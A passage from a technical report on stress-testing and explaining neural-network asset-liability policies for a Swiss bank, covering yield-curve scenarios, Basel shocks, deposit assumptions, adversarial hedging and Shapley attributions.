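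| Inversion (five years) | Borrowed mostly at ten years until the middle of year four. Bought three-year bonds at year two and none after the curve inverted. Borrowed much less short-term at the end | Short-term borrowing is expensive when the curve is inverted |
| Rise (fifteen years) | Invested mostly at three years and borrowed mostly at ten. When rates dipped in about years six and eight, invested less and borrowed more | The policy was positioning the bank for rates to rise again |
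| Inversion and return (fifteen years) | Made broadly similar trades, which left the bank with more to gain from rising rates | Maturity transformation can lose money on an inverted curve, so the policy did less of it |

Several of these decisions make economic sense. On an inverted curve, short-term rates are above long-term ones, so a bank should borrow less short-term, and the five-year policy did. In the steepening path, the bank gained when long rates rose because of the policy's earlier ten-year borrowing.

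The explanation for the three-year bonds is weaker. Englisch and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and their description of the inversion path partly contradicts it. They write that the curve was slightly below its starting position when the policy bought the bonds, but also that a steep rise began around the same month. In the steepening path, the curve was still close to its starting position at that point. If the policy bought before the rise, the three-year rate was probably no higher than in the steepening path, and something else must explain the difference. The researchers could check the three-year rate in the month of purchase.

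This interpretation of the dips in the third path depends on simulated rates tending to recover after a fall. The scenario generator determines whether they do, and a tester can check by collecting every similar dip in the test scenarios and seeing what followed. If rates don't usually recover, the policy's extra borrowing needs another explanation.

These paths are useful for finding behaviour that needs explaining, but they do not measure the policy's response to a single event. This is because, by year two, the paths differ in their whole history, including what the bank has bought and borrowed. To isolate the response to the dip in year six, the tester would rerun the same path up to the month before the dip, continue it without the dip, and compare the trades that follow with those in the original run.

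The researchers also calculated the sensitivity gaps after five and ten years in the two fifteen-year paths and found much the same pattern each time. The gaps were negative at most maturities below ten years, because short-term funding such as deposits financed part of the loans and bonds. The ten-year gap was small because the bank matched its ten-year mortgages with ten-year funding. Above ten years the gaps were mostly positive, because the policy regularly borrowed small amounts for fifteen years and the bank had few assets with maturities that long.

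Englisch and colleagues interpret the fifteen-year borrowing as a cheap hedge against parallel movements. A small amount is enough, because the value of a fifteen-year debt changes a lot when rates move. The overall sensitivity was therefore often close to zero. However, like the offset in the example with gaps at two and ten years, this hedge works only if long rates rise together with the others. In the Basel short-rate shock for the franc, the five-year rate rises by 0.72 points and the fifteen-year rate by only 0.06, so the hedge would pay almost nothing. The researchers describe all the gaps as relatively small, so the loss might be tolerable, but a treasury would want to know how large it is.

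### Groups of similar scenarios

Four paths cannot represent 1,600, and an average over all 1,600 can hide a weakness that appears only under certain curves. Englisch and colleagues therefore also selected five groups of 50 scenarios from the five-year test set:

- **Steep:** the largest difference between the fifteen-year and one-month rates at the end.
- **Up:** a final one-month rate above 2% and, among those scenarios, the steepest final curves.
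- **Down:** the lowest average rates at the end.
- **Inversion:** the smallest, or most negative, difference between long and short rates at the end.
- **Constant steepness:** the least variation in that difference over the five years.

They scored three strategies on each group: the time-varying schedule (their best benchmark) and the policies trained to five and fifteen years. The table shows each strategy's utility score as a certainty equivalent, in multiples of starting equity. Higher certainty equivalents and lower penalties are better.

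| Group | Certainty equivalent: schedule | Five-year policy | Fifteen-year policy | Penalty: schedule | Five-year policy | Fifteen-year policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Up | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Down | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Inversion | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Constant steepness | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

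By this measure of equity, all three strategies did best when rates fell and worst when they rose. The researchers suggest this is because every strategy left the bank exposed to rising rates near the end of the simulation, which is partly an effect of the horizon. Scoring the same groups at the end of year three would show how much of the pattern remains.

The network's lead over the schedule also varied, at about 0.07 when rates fell but only about 0.01 when they rose. Rising rates are the main danger in maturity transformation, so the network's advantage was smallest in the scenarios that most threaten the bank. The fifteen-year policy did worse than the schedule in the "up" and "inversion" groups, though it was not trained to maximise equity at year five.

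The schedule had its highest penalty in the "down" group, where its equity was also highest, while the two networks had almost no penalty there. Englisch and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the minimum reserve is a possible cause. In their model, the bank must hold more cash when short-term rates are negative, and a fixed schedule cannot raise extra cash in response. This explanation fits the schedule's second-highest penalty, which was in the "steep" group, where short-term rates are also likely to be low. If this explanation is right, the difference in penalties is some of the best evidence in the study that the networks react usefully to events.

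The groups have some weaknesses as a test. The researchers chose them mostly by the final curve, so the paths within a group can differ greatly before the end, and the information available to the policy along the way could not have identified the group. They also compared only results, which do not show the policy's decisions. A response test would sort scenarios by the information available to the policy at the time. For example, it could take the 50 steepest and 50 flattest curves at month 24 and compare the policy's trades in that month. The two groups should have similar balance sheets, so that the curve is the main difference between them.

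### Why the swap strategy hardly reacted

The clearest case of a policy failing to respond to the scenario comes from the version of the Swiss model with interest rate swaps. In almost every scenario, the policy entered ten-year receiver swaps, in which the bank receives the fixed rate, as fast as the rules allowed, at CHF 100 million a month, until it reached the cap of CHF 2.8 billion. In certain months, a year apart, it also entered the maximum amount of five-year payer swaps, in which the bank pays the fixed rate. Payments on these swaps were due just before the annual check of the minimum return, and the researchers think the policy used them to hedge against rising one-year rates.

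A sound policy would normally react to the curve here, because the income from a receiver swap depends on it. If the ten-year rate is 1% and the one-year rate is 0%, a swap on CHF 100 million initially earns about CHF 0.98 million a year after costs. If the ten-year rate is 1.5% and the one-year rate is 2.5%, it initially loses about CHF 1.02 million a year. The bank might still want the second swap as a hedge or because it expects short rates to fall, but it should rarely want the same amount in both cases. Englisch and colleagues also doubt that the best swap strategy would depend so little on the curve.

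One explanation is that swaps are cheap. On CHF 2.8 billion, the 0.02-point spread on swaps costs the bank CHF 0.56 million a year, while the 0.30-point spread on bonds would cost CHF 8.4 million. This explains why the policy used swaps instead of bonds, but not why the amount stayed the same as the curve changed. It may not explain why the policy received the fixed rate, either. The simulated interest rates included no premium for holding long-term bonds. In theory, later rises in short rates then cancel the early income from a fairly priced swap on average, so the policy may have been offsetting an exposure elsewhere on the balance sheet.

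The volume caps are a better explanation for the lack of reaction. Suppose that without a cap the policy would enter CHF 400 million of swaps on a steep curve and CHF 150 million on a flat one. With a cap of CHF 100 million, it enters CHF 100 million in both cases, and the tester sees no response. This fits the experiment without caps, in which the swap trades varied much more between scenarios. The caps also affect the test on the inversion path. The curve inverted in the second half of the five years, but a bank adding CHF 100 million a month can reach the total cap after 28 months. By the time the curve inverted, the policy had probably reached that cap and could have reacted only by entering more payer swaps.

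The network may still have been poorly trained, since constant decisions were a common sign of poor training in this study and a constant swap programme is easier to learn than a varying one. But its bond trades differed between scenarios, so it was still responding to them in some way. The researchers say it adjusted investments and borrowing to make the constant swap programme work. These adjustments matter because the full swap position would lose roughly CHF 200 million, before any offset, if rates rose by one point. The researchers published sensitivity gaps only for the versions without swaps, so it is unclear how well the bonds offset this loss.

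Overall, the caps are the most likely reason for the constant trades, and the low cost helps to explain why the policy kept reaching them. Because the simulation is differentiable, the researchers could test this directly. For a given state $x$ in which the policy is at the monthly cap, they could calculate

$$q(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\middle|\,x\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss on a path, $a$ is the amount of receiver swaps entered that month, and the average covers many futures starting from $x$. If $q$ is negative, more swaps would lower the loss, so the cap is holding the policy back. If it is positive, the policy would have done better with fewer swaps, and training has failed. The researchers could also raise the swap cost in steps from 0.02 to 0.30 points and retrain each time. At some cost, a well-trained policy should stop filling its quota on flat curves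 while still filling it on steep ones.

A strategy can make sense at today's interest rates without responding to changes in them. The bank had recently discussed a similar swap strategy, and the researchers consider it sensible for the interest rates of the time. But the treasury should treat the swaps as a fixed programme and decide separately when to stop it, because there is no evidence that the policy would stop it.

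### A protocol for testing scenarios

A treasury can run these tests in the following order. Before running the program, it should write down, for each test, the result it expects and the largest loss it would accept.

1. **Measure the exposure.** Calculate the sensitivity gaps at the start and after each year in a sample of scenarios. Report the parallel sensitivity together with the sum of the gaps without their signs. A small first number and a large second one mean that the bank depends on one part of the curve to protect it from another.
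2. **Apply the six Basel shocks to each of these balance sheets.** Use the sizes in force for the currency and compare the worst loss with 15% of Tier 1 capital. Include the balance sheets that the policy builds later, since today's may be safe only because the policy has not yet changed it.
3. **Measure the response.** Choose about 50 states from the test scenarios and change the level and then the slope of the curve, by 0.1 points and then by 0.5. Record the change in trades and convert it into gaps. Repeat with all the inputs recalculated.
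4. **Let the policy react over time.** Spread each Basel shock over six months, continue for at least two more years, and calculate the value of reacting, $R$, on several hundred paths. Run the best simple benchmark on the same paths. Shocks of this size may be outside anything the network saw in training, so a strange reaction is a reason to limit its use in such conditions, even if it does well in ordinary ones.
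5. **Compare groups of scenarios.** Sort them by the curve that the policy could see when it decided, and report trades, equity and breaches for each group. Look for groups in which the policy loses to the benchmark.
6. **Investigate any response close to zero.** Check whether the policy is at a limit, then change the limit or the trading cost and retrain. If the response is still zero and a simple rule that reacts does better, the network needs more training.
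7. **Search for the worst cases.** The Basel Committee calls this a reverse stress test. It starts from a serious loss and looks for the interest rates that would cause it. The treasury can begin with the 20 test paths on which the policy lost the most, make their rate movements gradually larger, and record when the bank first breaks a regulatory limit. A treasurer should then read the policy's trades on those paths month by month and mark the first one that a human would have refused to make.

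## Whether the strategy depends on the simulated futures

Most of these tests use yield curves from the same generator that produced the policy's training data, so they share any error in it. For example, a network trained on rates that always recover after a dip may learn to borrow heavily during dips, and this strategy will also do well on the test paths. The tester has to change the generator to find such a weakness.

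### What zero breaches in 1,600 paths can show

Neither Swiss policy broke its limit on the liquidity coverage ratio or the net stable funding ratio in any of the 1,600 test paths. If $p$ is the chance of a breach on one path, the chance of seeing none in 1,600 independent paths is $(1-p)^{1600}$. This equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1600}\approx 0.19\%$$

At 95% confidence, the breach rate is therefore below about 0.19%, or one path in 535. The bound rises to 0.30% for a limit breached on one path and 0.39% for a limit breached on two. These bounds apply to a whole path of five or fifteen years, not to a single year. They hold only if nobody used the same paths to choose between networks, so a bank should draw new paths for its final count.

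The bound holds only if the generator is right. Suppose a treasurer sees a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong, and thinks that the policy would then break the limit on 20% of paths. The overall breach rate could be as high as

$$0.9\times 0.19\%+0.1\times 20\%\approx 2.2\%$$

If the bank ran 160,000 paths and still found no breach, the first term would almost vanish, but the total would still be 2.0%.

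### How the Swiss study simulated interest rates

Englisch and colleagues built their generator from forward rates. A forward rate is the rate that the market sets today for a loan starting at a later date. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure how Swiss franc forward rates at each maturity changed from week to week in the past.
2. Find the patterns of movement that account for most of these changes, using principal component analysis. Keep the three largest and smooth each one across maturities.
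3. In every simulated month, move the curve by a random amount of each pattern. The typical size of these movements stays the same throughout, so the simulation has no calm or turbulent periods.
4. Add the drift that rules out riskless profits from combinations of bonds.
5. Treat the probabilities that the market uses to price bonds as the real probabilities of future events.

If $F_t(\tau)$ is the forward rate at time $t$ for a loan starting $\tau$ years later, one step of the simulation is

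$$F_{t+\Delta t}(\tau)=F_t(\tau)+\Big[\alpha(\tau)+\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial\tau}\Big]\Delta t+\sum_{j=1}^{3}V_j(\tau)\,\Delta W_j$$

where $V_j$ is the $j$-th pattern, $\Delta W_j$ is a random shock and $\alpha$ is the no-arbitrage drift. The slope term appears because today's rate for a loan starting in 24 months becomes, a month later, the rate for one starting in 23 months. If the forward rate for a loan in two years is 0.3%, the average simulated short-term rate in two years will be close to 0.3%. The starting curve sloped upwards, which largely explains why short-term rates rise in most of the simulated paths.

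The fifth step is a strong assumption. Under pricing probabilities, every bond has the same expected return over the next month, whatever its maturity, but actual investors may demand a premium for holding long-term bonds, which the bank issuing them pays. The Swiss policies borrowed mostly at ten years. If ten-year debt costs an extra 0.5 percentage points a year, a bank with equity of 10 and ten-year debt of 20 pays an extra 0.1 a year, or 1% of its equity. The simulation leaves this cost out, so it may make long-term borrowing look too cheap. Englisch and colleagues acknowledge that a premium would affect the learned strategies and call for tests of it.

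They also tried a simpler generator, the Hull-White version of the Vašiček model, and found that its curves varied too little to give convincing results. This model has one source of randomness, the short-term rate. When that rate changes by $\Delta r$, the rate at maturity $\tau$ changes by

$$\Delta y(\tau)=\frac{1-e^{-\kappa\tau}}{\kappa\tau}\,\Delta r$$

where $\kappa$ is the speed at which the short-term rate returns to its long-run level. With $\kappa=0.1$, a rise of one point in the short-term rate raises the two-year rate by 0.91 points and the ten-year rate by 0.63.

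The example bank from earlier, with equity of 10, gains 1.5 when the two-year rate rises by one point and loses 2.2 when the ten-year rate does. In this model, the gain would be 1.36 and the loss 1.39. These nearly cancel, so the bank would look almost perfectly hedged on every path, yet it lost 38% of its equity in the Basel steepener. Training a policy with this generator would not discourage it from taking that position.

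Three patterns are much better than one, but a policy that can borrow at 16 maturities could still offset all three and leave the bank exposed to any other movement. A treasury can test for this by taking actual monthly changes in the curve, subtracting the part the three patterns explain, and applying the remainder to the balance sheets the policy produces.

### Checking an explanation against the simulation

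Englisch and colleagues suggest that an expected rise in interest rates explains why the five-year policy borrowed heavily in the first month and held the money in cash. A rise lowers the present value of existing debt, which raises equity. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the cost of borrowing already includes the rise that forward rates predict.

Suppose the one-year rate is 0% and the forward rate for the following year is 1%, so the two-year rate is about 0.5%. A bank borrows 100 for two years and keeps the money in cash. After one year, the one-year rate has risen to 1%, matching the forward rate, and the remaining debt is worth 99.5. But the bank has also paid 0.5 in interest, so it has gained nothing. It gains only if rates rise by more than the forward rates implied, which does not happen on average in this generator. The bank also pays its borrowing spread of 0.15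 percentage points a year.

Something else must therefore make the early borrowing worthwhile. The bank makes the same loans whatever the policy does, so the margin customers pay over the market rate cannot be a reason to borrow more. The same applies to the profit on ten-year mortgages, where the matching debt only removes the interest rate risk.

Deposit rates could also produce a gain. The bank pays most depositors 60% of the market rate, capped at 3%, so its margin on those deposits is 0.4 percentage points at a market rate of 1%, 2 points at 5% and 4 points at 7%. Rising rates therefore make deposits more profitable if the bank invests the money. But deposit volumes are also fixed, and extra borrowing does not increase this margin.

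A more promising source is the treatment of cash, which earns zero in the model even when market rates are negative, up to an allowance of 30 times the minimum reserve. When short-term rates are negative, that is 75% of deposits, or 37.5 on the rounded starting balance sheet, where cash is 20. The initial three-year rate was only slightly above zero on an upward-sloping curve, so the one-month rate was probably negative. If the three-month rate is −0.75%, the bank can borrow at −0.60% including its spread and hold the money at 0%, earning 0.60 percentage points a year until rates rise. The researchers do not mention this possibility.

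The one-sided loss function provides another possible reason, even if the borrowing loses money on average. Let $s$ be the shortfall of final equity below its target, or zero if there is none, and let $g$ be the small change in final equity that the extra borrowing causes. The expected squared shortfall changes by approximately

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[s\,g]=-2\big(\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[g]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,g)\big)$$

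The policy can therefore lower its loss with a trade that pays off when the shortfall is large. Suppose final equity is 11 if rates rise and 12 if they fall, both equally likely, with a target of 12.17. Extra borrowing adds 0.10 to equity in the first case and subtracts 0.12 in the second. This lowers average equity by 0.01 but reduces the expected squared shortfall from 0.70 to 0.61. The borrowing would then be insurance against rising rates rather than a bet on them. This interpretation fits the finding that every strategy did worst when rates rose. It fits less well with the policy's early exposure, which meant the bank gained when rates rose, unless the borrowing also covers risks that the bank takes on later.

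Each explanation predicts something different when one part of the simulation changes:

| Possible reason for the early borrowing | Change to make before retraining | Result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at 0% beats negative market rates | Charge the negative market rate on all cash | Short-term borrowing in the first month falls |
| Insurance against rising rates | Score average final equity instead of squared shortfall | Long-term borrowing in the first month falls |
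| The liquidity limits require more cash | Remove the two limits that depend on cash | Total borrowing in the first month falls |
| An error in the generator makes debt too cheap | Correct the average bond returns | Borrowing falls at the mispriced maturities |

Before retraining, the researchers could check the maturities of the first month's borrowing. Three-month debt would suggest that the borrowing stems from the treatment of cash, because a ten-year bond costs about 1.5% in spreads at the outset. Ten-year debt would suggest that the borrowing serves as insurance.

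Testing the last explanation in the table requires many paths. If a ten-year bond's monthly return has a standard deviation of 1.9%, its average over 1,600 paths has a standard error of about 0.05%. The tester could then miss an error of 0.1% a month, or more than 1% a year, which is several times the borrowing spread. With 160,000 paths, the detectable error falls to about 0.1% a year. The test takes little computation because it uses only simulated curves, without the network.

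### Profits that exist only in the simulation

A generator based on past data can make some trades look profitable on average when they are not. Buehler and colleagues give the example of a share index that rose for ten years, from which a network would learn to hold shares and sell insurance against falls. They show that, with one common measure of risk and no trading costs, the learned hedge is exactly the sum of two strategies:

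$$a_{\text{learned}}=a_{\text{hedge}}+a_{\text{profit}}$$

The second part is the strategy the network would follow if it had nothing to hedge. It depends entirely on the average returns in the simulation, which are hard to estimate.

To remedy this, the researchers first train a network with an empty portfolio, so that it learns only to seek profit. They then reweight the paths, giving less weight to those where this strategy did well and more to those where it did badly. In the simplest case, a bond gains 1 on 60% of paths and loses 1 on 40%, for an average gain of 0.2. Changing the weights to 50% and 50% reduces the average gain to zero. If trading costs 0.1, the weights need to move only to 55% and 45%, because the average gain is then 0.1, which doesn't exceed the cost. Finally, the researchers train the real hedge on the reweighted paths.

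They tested the method on 100,000 simulated 30-day paths of the EURO STOXX 50 share index and its options. After reweighting, they trained a second profit-seeking network, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. In another simulated market, they compared an ordinary learned hedge with one trained on reweighted paths, then shifted the path probabilities against the ordinary hedge. The ordinary hedge's results became much worse, while the other's hardly changed. This test favours their method because they chose shifts that removed the returns the ordinary hedge relied on. Reweighting also cannot add events that the generator never produces.

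They measured the shifts by relative entropy, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Dropping 5% of the paths and weighting the rest equally gives a relative entropy of 0.05, and dropping 39% gives 0.5. These were the two sizes they used. A treasury can use the same measure to ask how easily different probabilities would erase a learned policy's lead over its benchmark. If the lead has average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ across paths and is roughly normally distributed, the smallest average lead under a shift of size $c$ is

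$$\bar d-\sigma_d\sqrt{2c}$$

In the five-year Swiss test, the network's lead over the time-varying schedule was 0.020 of starting equity. If the two results have a correlation of 0.8, $\sigma_d$ is about 0.022. A shift of 0.05 would reduce the lead to about 0.013, and a shift of 0.5 would eliminate it. Small errors in the generator's probabilities would therefore leave some of the lead, but it could disappear if the generator is badly wrong about which kinds of path are common.

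The Swiss generator already removes average gains on bonds in principle, because it uses pricing probabilities. Englisch and colleagues add that the bank's spreads and its inability to sell bonds limit how far a policy can exploit any errors that remain. A bank that expects to earn a premium on long-term bonds should add that premium explicitly and vary it to show how much of the strategy depends on it.

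### Training on a range of models

Researchers can train the network on many sets of generator parameters instead of one. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021) demonstrated this early on with share options in *Robust deep hedging*. They estimated five parameters of a share-price model for 20 large US companies, using 250-day windows between 2008 and March 2020, and took the lowest and highest estimates of each parameter as its range. During training, the program drew new values from these ranges at every step of every path, which made training about 25% slower.

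They then hedged an option on real prices for 30 trading days from 9 March 2020, as markets fell sharply in the pandemic, and repeated the test in three calmer periods. The table shows the size of the hedging error relative to the price of each hedge.

| Training | Crisis: average error | Crisis: largest error | Calmer periods: average error | Calmer periods: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
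| Latest parameter estimates | 5.89 | 12.56 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Ranges of parameters | 0.90 | 2.71 | 0.56 | 2.92 |

On average, training on ranges reduced the crisis error by 5.0 and increased the error in calmer periods by 0.11. It would therefore lower the average error across all periods if more than about 2% of them resembled that crisis. This estimate is rough because all 20 shares went through the same crisis. Lütkebohmert and colleagues also divide each error by the price of its own hedge, and wider ranges tend to make a hedge more expensive, so the larger denominator may account for some of the improvement.

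They also fixed one parameter at a time. Fixing the main volatility parameter raised the average crisis error to 5.14, almost as high as with all five fixed. Fixing either of the two drift parameters made little difference. The drift result may not hold for ALM, because the effect of drift grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of random movements grows only with its square root. Over five years, drift matters about six times as much, relative to random movements, as it does over 30 trading days.

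The range of models can also change which instruments a policy uses. When Armstrong and Tatlow trained networks with uncertain volatility, the hedge stayed close to gamma hedging even at realistic trading costs, but with known volatility and the same costs it moved well away. They also changed the loss function from the average error to the largest, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. It does show that a bank can't infer from one training set-up which instruments its policy would use under another.

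### Shifting the paths on purpose

Testing a strategy over a range of parameters covers only the errors that someone thought of. Adversarial tests search automatically for changes to the simulated paths that make the strategy perform worse. The program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change at each point of a path, then moves the path in the direction that increases the loss, up to a fixed limit on the size of the change.

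He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, applied this to a network that hedges an option in a simulated share market. The budget limits how far prices can move on average over all paths, so the program can concentrate the changes on the paths where they do the most damage. A budget of 0.01 raised the loss by only 2%, but a budget of 0.1 raised it from 1.93 to 2.45, and a budget of 0.5 raised it to 8.07.

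The same changes can improve training. At each step, the program creates harmful versions of the current paths and trains the network on both the original and harmful versions. With 5,000 original paths, this lowered the average loss on new data from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000, the loss was about 1.95 with or without the harmful versions. Much of the benefit therefore came from making up for scarce data, so a bank that can simulate as many yield curves as it likes should benefit less. He and colleagues also varied the simulated market's parameters by up to 10% in either direction and found a similar pattern.

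In their tests on real prices from March 2020, adversarial training gave a better result than training on fixed parameters for all five companies. When added to training on ranges of parameters, it improved the result for three companies and made it slightly worse for two. Each result comes from a single price path, so it is weak evidence of general performance.

In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) studied markets that change steadily over time. They divided the simulated data into eight consecutive blocks, trained on the first five, used the sixth to choose settings, and tested on the last two. Their method changes both the simulated paths and how probable each one is.

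| Training | Average of the worst outcomes in the last block |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 |
| Harmful probabilities | 8.13 |
| Harmful changes to paths | 7.81 |
| Both | 7.27 |
| Both, with more weight on recent data | 7.22 |

Using both changes reduced this loss by 19% but slightly lowered average profit. Giving more weight to recent data as well added little. The results were weaker on models fitted to real share prices, with training data from 2008 to 2019 and test data from 2024 and 2025. Risk fell in six of ten comparisons and stayed the same in three. Schneider and colleagues point out that the earlier periods had more severe falls than the test period, so the extra protection had less loss to prevent.

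These experiments all concern options, and nobody has published a similar test of a whole bank's policy. A treasury that tries one should allow the program to generate only yield curves that could occur. Otherwise the program may misprice bonds, and training will teach the network to deal with an impossible market. It is also worth splitting the data by date, as these experiments do, to test how the policy performs when market conditions change, because a random split puts similar conditions in the training and test sets.

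### The assumption about deposits

Krabichler and Teichmann wrote in 2020 that a treasury using Deep ALM needs a rich set of assumptions, including stress scenarios, about future deposits as well as markets. In the Swiss study, non-maturing deposits keep growing by 4% a year even if the market rate reaches 7% and customers earn only 3%. The simulated bank therefore keeps its deposits and earns its widest margin on the paths where a real bank would be most likely to lose deposits.

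This affects the finding that the policies never broke the liquidity limits. The study's formula counts 71% of cash as liquid assets and 17.6% of non-maturing deposits as expected outflow. Near the end of its horizon, the five-year policy had a median liquidity coverage ratio of 110%. If customers unexpectedly withdrew about 1.8% of deposits in cash, the ratio would fall below the required 105%. At the fifteen-year policy's median of 123%, it would take a withdrawal of about 6%. The simulated bank could quickly restore the ratio because it can always borrow any amount at 0.15 points above the fair rate, but a real bank may be unable to borrow during a run.

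Measured interest rate risk also depends on how long the bank assumes deposits will stay. Englisch and colleagues divide deposits into tranches with assumed maturities from one month to ten years, in proportions the bank supplied. A portfolio of evenly spaced ten-year tranches has an average remaining maturity of about five years, so its value falls considerably when rates rise. Because deposits are a liability, the bank counts this fall as a gain.

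The first example bank has equity of 10 and loses 0.7 when rates rise by one point. If its treasury moves 5 of its 50 in deposits from the one-month category to the ten-year category, the measured value of deposits falls by about 0.25 more when rates rise, and the measured loss drops from 7% of equity to 4.5%. If the treasury reclassifies 14, the measured loss disappears, even though the bank's assets and debts are the same and its customers can still withdraw their money at any time.

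Silicon Valley Bank, a US lender to technology companies, did something similar before it failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, and its own model showed too much risk from rising rates. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of the bank, in April 2022 the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The reviewers considered the change poorly supported. It reduced the measured mismatch between assets and deposits but not the bank's actual risk. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

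A learned policy could make such a change more dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption changed a measurement, and managers still had to decide what to do with the extra room under the limit. If a bank makes the same change and then retrains its network, training will automatically use that room whenever more exposure improves the score. The simulation could then show higher returns and no increase in breaches, even though the bank had taken on more real risk.

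To test this, the treasury can make deposits respond to the gap between the market rate $y$ and the rate $u$ that customers receive. A simple version sets annual deposit growth to

$$0.04-\beta\,(y-u)$$

With $\beta=5$, a gap of two points turns growth of 4% into a decline of 6%. The treasury can draw a different $\beta$ for each path, for example between 0 and 10, and add occasional sudden withdrawals that do not depend on interest rates. It should also limit borrowing or make it more expensive in the months with these withdrawals.

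The treasury then trains one policy, $\pi_A$, with fixed deposits and another, $\pi_B$, with responsive deposits, and runs both in the second simulation. The cost of the wrong assumption is

$$C=L_B(\pi_A)-L_B(\pi_B)$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss with responsive deposits. If $C$ is no larger than the difference between repeated training runs, the assumption has little effect on how well the strategy works. If it is large, the treasury should find out which trades cause it before choosing either policy. The same comparison works for any other part of the generator, such as the premium on long-term bonds or the number of patterns in the yield curve.

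Whenever the bank revises its deposit assumption, it should first recalculate its risk with the old policy and the same trades. Any fall in measured risk at that stage comes from the assumption alone, and the bank should not use it to justify a larger exposure until it has separate evidence about how its depositors behave.

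## Explaining the learned rule with attributions, transparent models and formulas

Benchmarks and scenario tests show what a policy does, but a treasurer may also want to read the rule behind it. Attribution leaves the network as it is and scores how much each input contributed to a decision. A transparent model, such as a set of decision trees, replaces the network from the start. Distillation trains the network as usual and then fits a simpler rule to its decisions. Most of the evidence on these methods in finance comes from option hedging, where the policy chooses one or two positions a day, while the Swiss bank's policy chooses 29 amounts a month.

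### Scoring each input's share of a decision

The usual attribution method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply his method to policies by treating the inputs as the players and the decision as the payoff.

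Suppose a policy borrows CHF 40 million at ten years in an average month and CHF 120 million this month. Two inputs, the ten-year rate and the bank's interest rate sensitivity, differ from their averages. The tester runs the network on every combination of average and current values for these two inputs.

| Inputs set to this month's values | Borrowing (CHF m) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Ten-year rate only | 60 |
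| Sensitivity only | 70 |
| Both | 120 |

Changing the rate first adds 20, but changing it after the sensitivity adds 50. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

$$\phi_{\text{rate}}=\tfrac12\big[(60-40)+(120-70)\big]=35,\qquad \phi_{\text{sens}}=\tfrac12\big[(70-40)+(120-60)\big]=45$$

The two shares add up to 80, the whole difference between this month and an average one. Shapley proved that no other method meets a short list of fairness conditions. These include that the shares add up to the total, are equal for inputs that contribute equally, and are zero for an input that never changes anything. The amount of computation grows quickly, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

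*Learning to Hedge Swaptions* reports Shapley values for 3,000 decisions by networks that hedge with two interest rate swaps. The general level of interest rates strongly influenced the decisions under all three loss functions. Every input pushed the two swap positions in opposite directions, which suggests the second swap mainly offsets exposure created by the first. A treasurer could check this by calculating the combined exposure.

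### When inputs move together

To fill in the row "sensitivity only", the tester must give the network a value for the missing ten-year rate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to choose it. The interventional version inserts a baseline value regardless of the other inputs, which measures how the decision changes when only that input changes. The conditional version uses values that normally accompany the known inputs, which measures how much the input reveals about the decision. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, and interest rates at neighbouring maturities depend on each other.

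Take a policy that borrows an extra CHF 20 million for each point by which the ten-year rate exceeds its average, and ignores the nine-year rate. Both rates are now one point above average. The interventional version gives 20 to the ten-year rate and 0 to the nine-year rate. If the two rates vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional version gives

$$\phi_{10}=20-10\rho,\qquad \phi_{9}=10\rho$$

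With a correlation of 0.99, the shares are 10.1 for the ten-year rate and 9.9 for the nine-year rate. The network ignores the nine-year rate, but that rate gets almost half the credit because it closely predicts the ten-year rate.

The interventional version therefore looks better for an audit, but it runs the network on yield curves that could not occur. If the tester keeps the nine-year rate at 1% and sets the ten-year rate to 2%, the implied forward rate for the tenth year is about 11%. The training data contained nothing like this, so the network's output on such a curve is little guide to its normal behaviour. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for this reason.

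The swaption experiment has a milder form of the same problem. The software replaced missing inputs with random noise, although shocks to the level and slope of the curve had a correlation of −0.63. The short-term rate in that model is the sum of level and slope, so the noise probably produced short-term rates that the simulator would rarely generate.

People's preferences are not enough to decide which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest draws each missing input separately, which creates an even larger number of impossible input combinations.

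Rankings of inputs can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking can reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Two networks can perform equally well even if one relies on the nine-year rate and the other on the ten-year rate. A faithful ranking must put a different rate first for each network, so it changes with the random starting weights. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

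Their remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 trained models and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. The survey covers prediction models, but the proof requires only that equally good models rank the inputs differently, which could easily happen when an ALM policy is trained repeatedly. For a yield curve, the tester can also solve the problem with less computation by treating the whole curve as one input and the balance sheet as another, and replacing the curve only with a complete curve from another scenario. This doesn't show which maturity mattered, but a test of the policy's response to broad curve movements can answer that question better.

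### When an input results from earlier decisions

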